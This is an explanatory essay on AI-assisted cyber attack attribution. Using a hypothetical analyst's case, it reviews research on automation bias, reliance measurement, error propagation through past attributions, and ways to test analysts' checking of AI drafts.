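The best argument for feedback comes from research in which people and software teach each other. *Reciprocal Human-Machine Learning* (Te'eni, Yahav and colleagues, 2023) describes Fusion, a system for sorting text messages. An expert and a model classify messages, exchange feedback on the results, adjust their criteria and repeat the cycle. The researchers developed Fusion on forums about drug trafficking and hacking, and tracked both the people and the models over eight cycles in two experiments.

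Cohen, Te'eni and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI Enhancement of Cyber Threat Intelligence*, applied this method to 6,651 messages from an online hackers' forum. Two cybersecurity experts worked with the software to distinguish professional hackers from amateurs. Detection became more accurate over time, and the experts' understanding also improved, judging by their concept maps (diagrams of the ideas they used and the connections between them). In these maps, the experts described a professional threat in terms of a hacker's capabilities, intent and behaviour.

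Other work by members of the same team is consistent with these findings. In *The Design of Reciprocal Learning between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, which also used Fusion on two collections of cyber texts, experts improved the software's classifications over time. *Detecting terrorist influencers using reciprocal human-machine learning*, by Lewinsky, Te’eni and colleagues, applied the method to 6,000 posts from jihadist forums on the darknet.

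Lind's firm could reasonably expect similar gains in sorting forum posts, and might find the advertisement for the loader sooner. The research is much weaker evidence about attribution. Cohen and colleagues had only two experts, and the task was to recognise a kind of hacker, not to establish who had carried out an intrusion. The software was a text classifier, although Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, describe the experiment as one with large language models, which makes it sound closer to Lind's assistant than it was.

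Pekaric and colleagues also warn that people's decisions come to resemble a model's over time. If analysts' judgements move closer to the model's while the model learns from the analysts, the two will agree more often even if neither becomes more accurate. Checking whether accuracy has improved requires comparing their attributions with answers obtained independently of both.

### Accuracy or agreement

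Feedback can work well when the correct answers are known. In *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*, people decided whether records showed a threat. Because the researchers knew which ones did, they could pick the four participants who had scored highest, at 88%, and train a model on their decisions. On 100 new cases, the model was right 86% of the time, compared with 71% for the remaining participants.

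Lind's firm can check very few of its attributions against a known answer. Suppose each of 100 cases has only two suspects. The assistant is right in 80 cases and Lind in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in about 62 cases, made up of 56 in which both are right and six in which both are wrong. If the firm then retrains the assistant on Lind's corrections until it always gives her answer, agreement rises from 62% to 100%, but the assistant's accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

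If Lind had been right in 90 cases instead, the same training would have raised the assistant's accuracy to 90%. Agreement would again have risen to 100%, so her manager could not have used the agreement rate to tell the good outcome from the bad one.

A firm could keep the model unchanged and adjust how much weight it gives to the model and to each analyst. *Human–Machine Collaborative Learning for Streaming Data-Driven Scenarios* proposes basing such weights partly on past performance. In medicine, *Human–machine cooperation meta-model for clinical diagnosis* combined a model's diagnoses with those of human experts, taking each expert's record into account. This raised accuracy in almost all groups when there were enough cases to measure the experts' skill. The samples ranged from 30 to 150 cases, but few analysts have worked on even 30 attributions that were later confirmed. Without confirmed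 cases, the firm would be measuring past agreement instead of accuracy, and would give the most weight to whoever agreed with the majority.

Many of Lind's corrections don't have this problem. When she tells the assistant that it missed the remark on page 31, or that it listed a Google address as malicious, anyone can open the report and check. Her firm can safely use these corrections to improve how the assistant extracts facts. No one can check "It was Salt Ferry" that way, so the firm should keep it out of the training data until evidence from outside the case file supports it.

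### When everyone has the report

Once Lind's firm publishes the attribution, other firms can add it to their libraries, where tools like AURA will find it.

ABR uses past attributions as background facts, and Karafili and colleagues warn that an error in one of them can pass into new results. Their example is the attack on Sony Pictures. They say the case against North Korea was built on an earlier claim that the country had attacked South Korean banks in 2013. They don't argue that the earlier claim was false, but if it was, the Sony attribution loses some of its support.

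ABR's rule about similar malware could let one wrong attribution lead to others. Two programs count as similar if they share code, hide their code in a similar way or use similar command servers, or if one is a modified version of the other. Suppose Salt Ferry wrote the Varnholt loader, but ABR's background facts link the loader to Tin Lantern. If another Salt Ferry program used a similar command server, ABR could attribute that program to Tin Lantern too. If an analyst accepted that result and entered it as a new fact, it could support another wrong attribution.

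Past attributions also affect the starting estimate. Lind might put Tin Lantern at 20% because it carried out six of the last 30 port intrusions. Suppose her firm wrongly attributes five more port intrusions to the group because they involved the same loader. The record becomes 11 out of 35, or 31%. When the loader turns up at another port, an analyst who applies its ratio of 4 will reach 65% instead of 50%, and will write "likely" instead of "roughly even chance". The loader has again counted twice, as evidence and through the record of earlier cases.

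Karafili and colleagues considered leaving past attributions out of ABR. They concluded that this would make attribution harder because analysts would need much more evidence for each case. They also point out that investigators routinely use past attributions to recognise groups and learn their methods. Without past attributions, Lind could say that the loader matched two earlier intrusions, but she could not name Tin Lantern, because that is her firm's name for a set of past attributions.

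### Keeping track of where a judgement came from

A firm can keep using old attributions if it records what each one rests on. Lind's entry for Varnholt might read:

> M. Lind put the probability that this was Tin Lantern at 80%, based on the loader (likelihood ratio 4) and an even starting chance. This judgement depends on our attribution of two earlier intrusions. We have no confirmation from outside the firm.

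A colleague who found this would know not to count the loader again. If the firm later revised its attribution of one of the earlier intrusions, it could search for every entry that depended on that attribution.

ABR shows the rules and evidence behind each conclusion as text and as a diagram, and it keeps past attributions of malware as separate facts that a user can change. Karafili and colleagues found the explanations useful when they tried ABR on published cases, but they did not test whether an analyst would spot a mistake carried over from an old attribution.

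The assistant could also keep evidence and conclusions in separate stores. It would answer first from the logs, the malware analysis and descriptions of earlier intrusions, and only then show what previous analysts had concluded. If the two disagreed, Lind would know to investigate. The separation would be imperfect because some descriptions of evidence, such as "Tin Lantern's loader", contain a conclusion, and somebody would have to replace them with neutral labels. Nobody seems to have tested whether separate stores or records of origin make attributions more accurate.

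As another precaution, the firm could rerun old cases after removing the attacker's name from the file, along with every report that discussed the case or repeated its conclusion, to see whether the assistant still reached the same answer. Rani and Shukla's test of AURA on held-out reports came close to this, but it checked whether AURA could reproduce the published names, not whether those names were right. A firm would learn most from unpublished cases, since the model can't have seen their labels in training.

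The firm could also deliberately relabel one old intrusion from Tin Lantern to Salt Ferry, rerun 30 later cases and count how many conclusions changed. If 12 did, those 12 depended on a single past judgement, and an analyst should recheck the evidence for it. The firm could run this test without knowing who carried out any of the attacks, and could do so before publishing another accusation.

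## How automation bias arises and what reduces it

Lind's assistant will sometimes identify the wrong attacker or miss a clue, however carefully the firm keeps its records. People are less likely to notice these errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or lack of output, instead of checking the evidence themselves.

An analyst makes an error of commission when she acts on wrong advice, for example by accepting the assistant's incorrect attribution to Tin Lantern. She makes an error of omission when she overlooks something because it is missing from the tool's output, as Lind did with page 31. Omissions are harder to catch because there is nothing on the screen for her to question.

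People can also trust a tool too little. Researchers call this disuse, and false alarms often cause it (*Trusting the Tool*, 2026). A firm that only makes its analysts more suspicious may therefore lose as many right answers as it gains, because the analysts may also reject the tool's correct advice.

### From the summary to the signature

If the assistant's summary of the old reports omits the remark on page 31, and the assistant names Tin Lantern before Lind has weighed the evidence, the name can act as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjust too little. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people made estimates after seeing a potentially misleading figure. The figure influenced them more when they saw it before the relevant information than when they saw it after. On a scale where 0 means staying at the anchor and 1 means reaching the true value, the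 average was 0.51 when the figure came first and 0.68 when it came second. With an anchor of 20 and a true value of 100, those averages would correspond to estimates of about 61 and 74. The assistant's early answer may bias Lind's probability for Tin Lantern in the same way, although she is choosing between names rather than estimating a number.

Next Lind reads the justification. AURA gave fluent reasons for blaming APT29 when its source report was about APT28. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that such explanations make a model's output more credible. A page of clear reasons looks like the result of a check, so she may feel that she doesn't need to check the attribution herself.

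Lind's manager then sees that she and the assistant agree, and counts this as two opinions, even though Lind got hers from the assistant. If they had disagreed, the manager might have asked to see the reports.

The June 2026 essay in the CIA's journal that warned of analysts converging on the most common interpretation also argues that generative AI affects their work well before anyone writes a conclusion. According to the essay, AI affects how analysts frame a problem and which options they consider, and can do so again each time they return to the problem. Confident, well-organised text may also give analysts an illusion of understanding, which they pass on to colleagues. Junior analysts may lose some of the discussions with mentors that teach them judgement. The essay is useful as a list of possible problems, but it reports no experiments and so can't show how often they occur.

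### Why people skip the check

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automation in aviation, medicine and the military. They explained automation bias by how people divide their attention. People were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot else to think about.

Skipping a check can also be a deliberate choice. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) describes research in which people weighed the effort of verifying an answer against the ease of accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people that fits this explanation. Participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI.

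Lind faces the same trade-off. Suppose the assistant makes a serious omission in one case out of ten. If she reads every report, which takes twenty hours per case, she will find one omission per 200 hours of work. If a ten-minute search for signs that someone else had the loader would reveal half of these omissions, she will find one per 200 minutes, so she is much more likely to keep doing the search than to keep reading every report.

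More accurate tools may make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a tool that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A more accurate tool can still leave fewer errors uncaught. For example, an analyst who catches half of a tool's 40 errors misses 20, while one who catches only one of a better tool's ten errors misses nine. However, each of the better tool's errors is more likely to reach a customer.

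Experience seems to reduce automation bias. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often copied its output or checked it only superficially. Ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished. If that holds for attribution, a manager who wants analysts to understand their cases may have to accept fewer reports.

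### Security analysts and the emails a tool had cleared

Some of the best evidence from security work comes from Microsoft's trial of its own product, an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, randomly assigned 167 professional security analysts to work with or without the agent. Each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Analysts in one group saw the agent's verdicts and brief reasons, and learned that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

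The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each analyst's queue. One was a harmless email with a "malicious" verdict. The other was a malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict and a plausible reason for it. The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing any verdicts.

| | Saw the agent's verdicts | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Called a harmless email malicious when the agent had wrongly flagged it | 54% | 48% |
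| Missed a malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared | 46% | 17% |
| Passed a harmless email that the agent had rightly cleared | 86% | 65% |

The small difference in the top row could be due to chance. Analysts apparently did not approve the agent's alarms automatically, but they were much more likely to miss an attack once the agent had cleared it. This resembles Lind's omission, though the analysts' error was easier to avoid because they had the malicious email in front of them, while Lind never saw page 31.

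Trusting the agent's clearances was quite reasonable under the rules of the trial. Of the 20 emails it cleared in each queue, 19 were harmless. Analysts who saw its verdicts judged about four more of these harmless emails correctly, but caught about 0.3 fewer malicious emails on average. The trial awarded one point for correctly judging a harmless email and four for a malicious one, so they gained about four points and lost just over one. An agency preparing to accuse a state should weigh the errors differently, because handling four routine cases well doesn't make up for a wrong accusation.

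Bono concludes that there is little benefit in showing analysts the emails the agent has cleared, since they usually agree with it. Skipping those emails would save a lot of time, but the analysts who saw the wrong verdicts still caught 54% of the planted attacks. A firm that never showed analysts the cleared emails would catch none of those attacks.

The order of the emails may explain part of the difference. Analysts with the agent always saw its flagged emails first, so the wrongly cleared attack came sixth or later, when they may have been tired. In the control group, the attack could appear anywhere in the order. A third group had the agent's order but not its verdicts and would have made a fairer comparison, but the main results for planted errors don't include that group.

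### Students with and without a model

Pekaric and colleagues warned that people's decisions come to resemble a model's. They ran two focus groups of master's students with backgrounds in cybersecurity. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. Their tasks ranged from spotting phishing emails to choosing defences against different threats.

The models seem to have helped a lot with one legitimate email, which 18% of the unaided students and 88% of the aided students judged correctly. The 18% is two of 11 students, but 88% of the ten aided students is not a whole number, so perhaps only eight answered and seven were right. The paper also gives the range of the unaided students' scores on the five emails as 64% to 100%, which contradicts the 18%.

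In one of the hard tasks, the students matched four defences to four threats. All ten aided students matched redundancy (keeping spare copies and systems) with ransomware, and deception technology with advanced persistent threats. They split evenly on the other two pairs. Each defence went with one threat, so the ten students gave only two different sets of answers. If automated response was the right defence against attacks that flood a service with traffic, as the paper suggests, five students made the same mistakes.

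The unaided students disagreed more, but a simple vote among them would have produced the better of those two sets of answers. A vote among the aided students would have ended in a tie.

The paper's text doesn't match its figure on this task. According to the text, aided students often misapplied redundancy to advanced persistent threats and unknown software flaws, but the figure shows that none did. The text also reports that aided students matched automated response with flooding attacks more often than unaided students, although five students in each group did so.

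Open questions showed more clearly what a model might add to students' answers or remove from them. When asked how to prevent phishing, 70% of aided students recommended training, compared with 27% of unaided students. But only unaided students suggested some practical ideas, such as logging in with a fingerprint or placing the email server in a separate part of the network.

Pekaric and colleagues used a convenience sample and describe the study as exploratory. The groups were so small that one student changes a score by nine or ten percentage points. The unaided students were about four and a half years older on average, and no student worked both with and without aid. The results don't show what advice each student received, so we can't tell which errors a model caused.

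The same problem weakens a finding about resilience, which the researchers measured by asking how well people recover from stress. Among the ten aided students, more resilient people tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.86. The researchers suggest that resilient people make better use of a model, but showing this would require comparing each student's results with and without one.

### What analysts asked GPT-4

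In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire put to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts worked in security operations centres, where staff investigate alerts from customers' networks. They asked about computer commands in about 31% of their questions, for help with writing in 22%, and about code in 11%. They asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious, in only about 4%.

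CSIRO (2025), the Australian science agency that analysed the data, said the analysts preferred evidence and context that supported their own decisions. This fairly describes how the analysts asked questions, but it doesn't show how much they relied on the answers.

An analyst who asks GPT-4 what a command does may learn that it tries to log in without a password. GPT-4 often also pointed out suspicious behaviour and recommended next steps. If the analyst then escalates the alert without looking further, she has relied on a verdict she didn't ask for. Similarly, Lind could ask whether anyone had ever sold the loader. If the assistant replied that it had found no sign of a sale, she might rule out the criminals without ever asking who broke into Varnholt.

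Singh and colleagues read some of GPT-4's replies but did not classify them systematically. They had no data on whether the replies were right or led to better decisions. The trial's rules may also have discouraged analysts from asking GPT-4 for verdicts. It had no access to the firm's internal systems, and analysts could not give it confidential data, so they would have struggled to show it a whole case.

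The participants were volunteers, and one of them sent about 600 of the questions. Only one of the 45 had attributing attacks among their listed job duties. The low share of requests for verdicts is therefore weak evidence of what attribution analysts would ask, especially if their tool could read the whole case file.

### Advice that sounds certain

*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) recorded whether people followed a model's advice. In the study, 34 people tried to identify phishing emails with help from Llama 2, and 24 others, none of them professional security analysts, tried to identify intrusions in network data with help from GPT-4. Everyone also did part of the task alone.

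| F1 score | Model alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Network intrusions | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

In both tasks the human-AI pair did better than either member alone, unlike the average pair in the reviews by Vaccaro and colleagues. Most of the gain on intrusions came from reducing the share missed from 41% to 25%. But each person judged only two samples of network data alone and two with GPT-4. They always worked alone first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

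People who started with a wrong answer corrected it on the model's advice 28 times and ignored correct advice 14 times. In eight cases, people gave up a correct answer because the model advised them wrongly. People therefore ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice, partly because the model gave more good advice than bad. Of the replies about emails, 79% were accurate, 9% were wrong and the rest were inconclusive.

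In the email task, the odds that people followed the model's advice were almost five times as high when it was confidently worded as a definite answer. One participant wrote that the AI "convinced me to change my mind (easily)". Because 98% of the replies pointed to particular parts of the email, the presence of evidence alone didn't show which replies to trust. Lind could have the same difficulty with an assistant that cites a source for every sentence.

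### Experiments on aircraft identification

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) analyses the best-known experiment on automation bias in national security, a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, conducted before most people used chatbots. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, attributed to either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

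People with a little knowledge and experience of AI were the most willing to follow it. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to overconfidence among people who know a little. Because some of the advice was right, these figures measure how open people were to AI advice, not how often it misled them.

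Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. According to the paper, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the survey group, and rejected correct advice in 44.4%, compared with 45.1%.

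These percentages seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%.

The figure for rejecting correct advice is less reliable. The cadets "rejected" it 229 times in 516 rounds. If the AI was correct in about half of those rounds, they would have turned down almost nine in ten correct suggestions, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes many cases where a cadet had already given the correct answer and had no reason to change it.

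Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the cadets' advantage may have causes besides their training. The cadets scored 77% in the practice rounds, while the public scored 52%, about what guessing would produce. The two surveys were also three years apart.

Cadets resemble military users more closely than the general public does, but neither experiment tested intelligence analysts, and the cadet study did not measure omissions. Attribution analysts also have days or weeks to think, which gives them more time to check a tool's advice but also to build an argument around a mistake.

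### How to measure reliance

To find out whether analysts rely on a tool sensibly, a firm has to measure how often they accept its right answers and how often they accept its wrong ones. Suppose an assistant names the right attacker in 63 of 100 cases, as AURA did at its best. When analysts reject its advice, they find the right attacker in half the cases it got wrong, but they always lose the answer in cases it got right. The number of correct attributions is then

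63a + 37 × (1 − b) × 0.5

where a is the share of right advice they accept and b is the share of wrong advice they accept. For analysts who accept 95% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice, this gives 59.9 + 3.7, or about 64.

| Analysts | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Correct attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63 |
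| Rarely question the assistant | 95% | 80% | 89% | 64 |
| Question it selectively | 90% | 40% | 72% | 68 |
| Question it at random | 72% | 72% | 72% | 51 |
| Distrust it | 60% | 20% | 45% | 53 |

The analysts who rarely question the assistant add less than one correct attribution per 100 cases, despite the time they spend on reviews. Those who question it selectively add about five. The random group accepts as much advice as the selective group but gets 17 fewer cases right, so a manager could not tell these two groups apart just by how often they overruled the assistant.

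The table also shows how much the analyst's agreement should raise a reviewer's confidence in the assistant's answer. Before hearing from the analyst, the reviewer should give the answer a 63% chance of being right. The analyst's agreement raises that chance to only 67% if she rarely questions the assistant's answers, but to 79% if she questions them selectively.

The firm also needs to know how well the analyst and the assistant would each do alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) points out that nobody can observe this while the two work together. The paper proposes repeating some tasks with only the person and others with only the model, and doing more of whichever comparison needs more evidence. In its medical data, clinicians with AI beat clinicians without it but did not beat the AI alone. A hospital that made only one of those comparisons could draw the wrong conclusion.

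The firm could run these tests on staged intrusions. A tester could build a case like Varnholt in which the intruder had bought the loader, then give some analysts an assistant's draft attributing the intrusion to Tin Lantern and others a draft attributing it to criminals.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Many researchers recommend making people think before they see a tool's advice, an approach they call cognitive forcing. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a version that an attribution team could easily copy. The software hides the model's output until the person has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and their confidence in it from 0% to 100%.

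The evidence for such methods is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that in one-off decisions they have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have. But it also cites a 373-person experiment on judging the risk of violence in psychiatry, in which three such methods failed. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites studies in which such methods may have made automation bias worse.

An analyst's early judgement can itself become an anchor. If Lind writes down Tin Lantern first, she may defend that answer against good evidence from the assistant. The accounting paper calls it an open question whether recording an estimate reduces harmful reliance or entrenches a mistake.

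Everyone in the aircraft experiments gave an answer before seeing any advice, and some still switched to a wrong one. The experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so it is unclear how many mistakes, if any, answering first prevented.

At Varnholt, the method would help only if Lind used it early enough. If she read the assistant's summary and then recorded her view, that view would be independent of the assistant's conclusion, but she would still not know about page 31. She should read at least the original reports on the loader before opening the summary. The record would also show later whether the assistant had changed her mind and in which direction.

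### Evidence before names

The anchoring experiment supports showing an analyst the evidence before the suspect's name. Singh and colleagues recommend a similar design for security operations centres, though their study of questions did not test it. In this design, tools show log excerpts, commands and links to ATT&CK techniques without a verdict.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes another approach, in which the tool gives evidence for and against each possible answer instead of recommending one. It also cites a study in which people relied less on wrong answers when the model listed its sources, though the model did not explain how those sources supported its answers.

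Evidence helps mainly when it is easy to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. A link to the sentence that identifies the loader would therefore help Lind more than two pages of reasoning.

Putting the evidence first doesn't solve the problem of omissions, because the assistant still chooses what to show. It could at least state what it looked for and failed to find:

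> We searched 40 reports for signs that anyone outside Tin Lantern had the loader and found none.

That sentence would be wrong, but it would give Lind a claim she could check with a quick search instead of an omission she couldn't see.

There is less evidence that showing analysts several suspects instead of one reduces automation bias. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* notes that a single recommendation can introduce bias when people's preferences differ. That applies more to shopping than to attribution, where the right answer doesn't depend on what the analyst prefers.

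In AURA's test, a second name would have helped only a little. With GPT-4o, an analyst who examined both names could have corrected at most three of the model's 11 mistakes. Analysts may also anchor on the order of a ranked list. A firm could test whether they consider lower-ranked suspects more seriously when the names are listed alphabetically, with "none of these" at the end.

### Showing how sure the tool is

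People readily followed definite answers in the email experiment by Tariq and colleagues, so an assistant should sound certain only when it is usually right. *First Impressions* (2026) cites an experiment in which showing a model's confidence score helped people adjust how much they trusted it. The West Point cadets also responded to information about reliability, changing their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the survey described the source of the advice as extensively tested, but in 4.6% when it described the source as still being tested. The comparison group from the general public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions.

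Telling people only that an answer is "more likely" may not be enough for them to weigh the advice correctly. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people judged from an image whether someone was over 21, with advice from an AI phrased this way. The paper suggests that people may not treat such advice as evidence of a known strength, as Bayes' rule would require. It leaves the question of whether a calibrated probability would work better to future experiments.

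Accurate figures are of limited use if they describe only the average case. The analysts in Bono's trial knew that 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right, which was the exact rate in their queues. The figures justified trusting those verdicts more than the agent's alarms, and the analysts did so, but almost half still missed the planted attack.

A figure tied to the facts of the case would be more useful. At Varnholt, the assistant might put the probability that Tin Lantern was responsible at 80% if the loader was private and 50% if someone had sold it. Lind would then know to check whether the loader had been sold.

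### When analysts reject good advice

Warning analysts about automation bias could make them behave like the distrustful group in the table, who got 53 cases right when always accepting the assistant's answers would have given them 63. Singh and colleagues note that delaying an AI's output can reduce over-reliance but also risks making people rely on it too little.

Mistakes can quickly discourage people from using a model. One of the eSentire analysts stopped using GPT-4 after two wrong answers in a row, although others kept using it after similar errors. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* also reports that a group of threat-intelligence professionals, who had plenty of experience in their field but little familiarity with language models, named invented facts and the difficulty of checking answers as the main barriers to using the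 models.

Trusting a tool too little can have consequences as serious as trusting it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress.

Lind might overreact in a similar way after learning about page 31. Suppose that in her next case the assistant warns her that a loader has been for sale, and she ignores the warning because she no longer trusts the assistant. She would make the same mistake about a different loader, this time with the evidence on her screen. She could avoid this just by opening the report the assistant cites, even if she doesn't trust the assistant in general.

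### Planting errors on purpose

A manager who tests reviewers by removing evidence from finished drafts could also plant wrong conclusions, as Bono did, and reveal them before anything reached a customer. Bono's trial shows that planted errors can measure reliance, but not that they make analysts more careful. The finding that people make fewer automation-bias errors with tools of varying accuracy suggests they might, but also that frequent planted errors could lead analysts to distrust a good assistant.

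The test should therefore include sound drafts as well as faulty ones, and should count wrong names separately from missing evidence. Over a year, a firm might give its analysts 20 sound drafts, 10 drafts that name the wrong group, and 10 that leave out an important clue. If the analysts caught eight of the wrong names but only two of the omissions, more warnings about confident answers would do little good, and the firm should instead give them time to search the original reports. If they also rejected eight of the 20 sound drafts, the firm would need to show them where the assistant is usually right.
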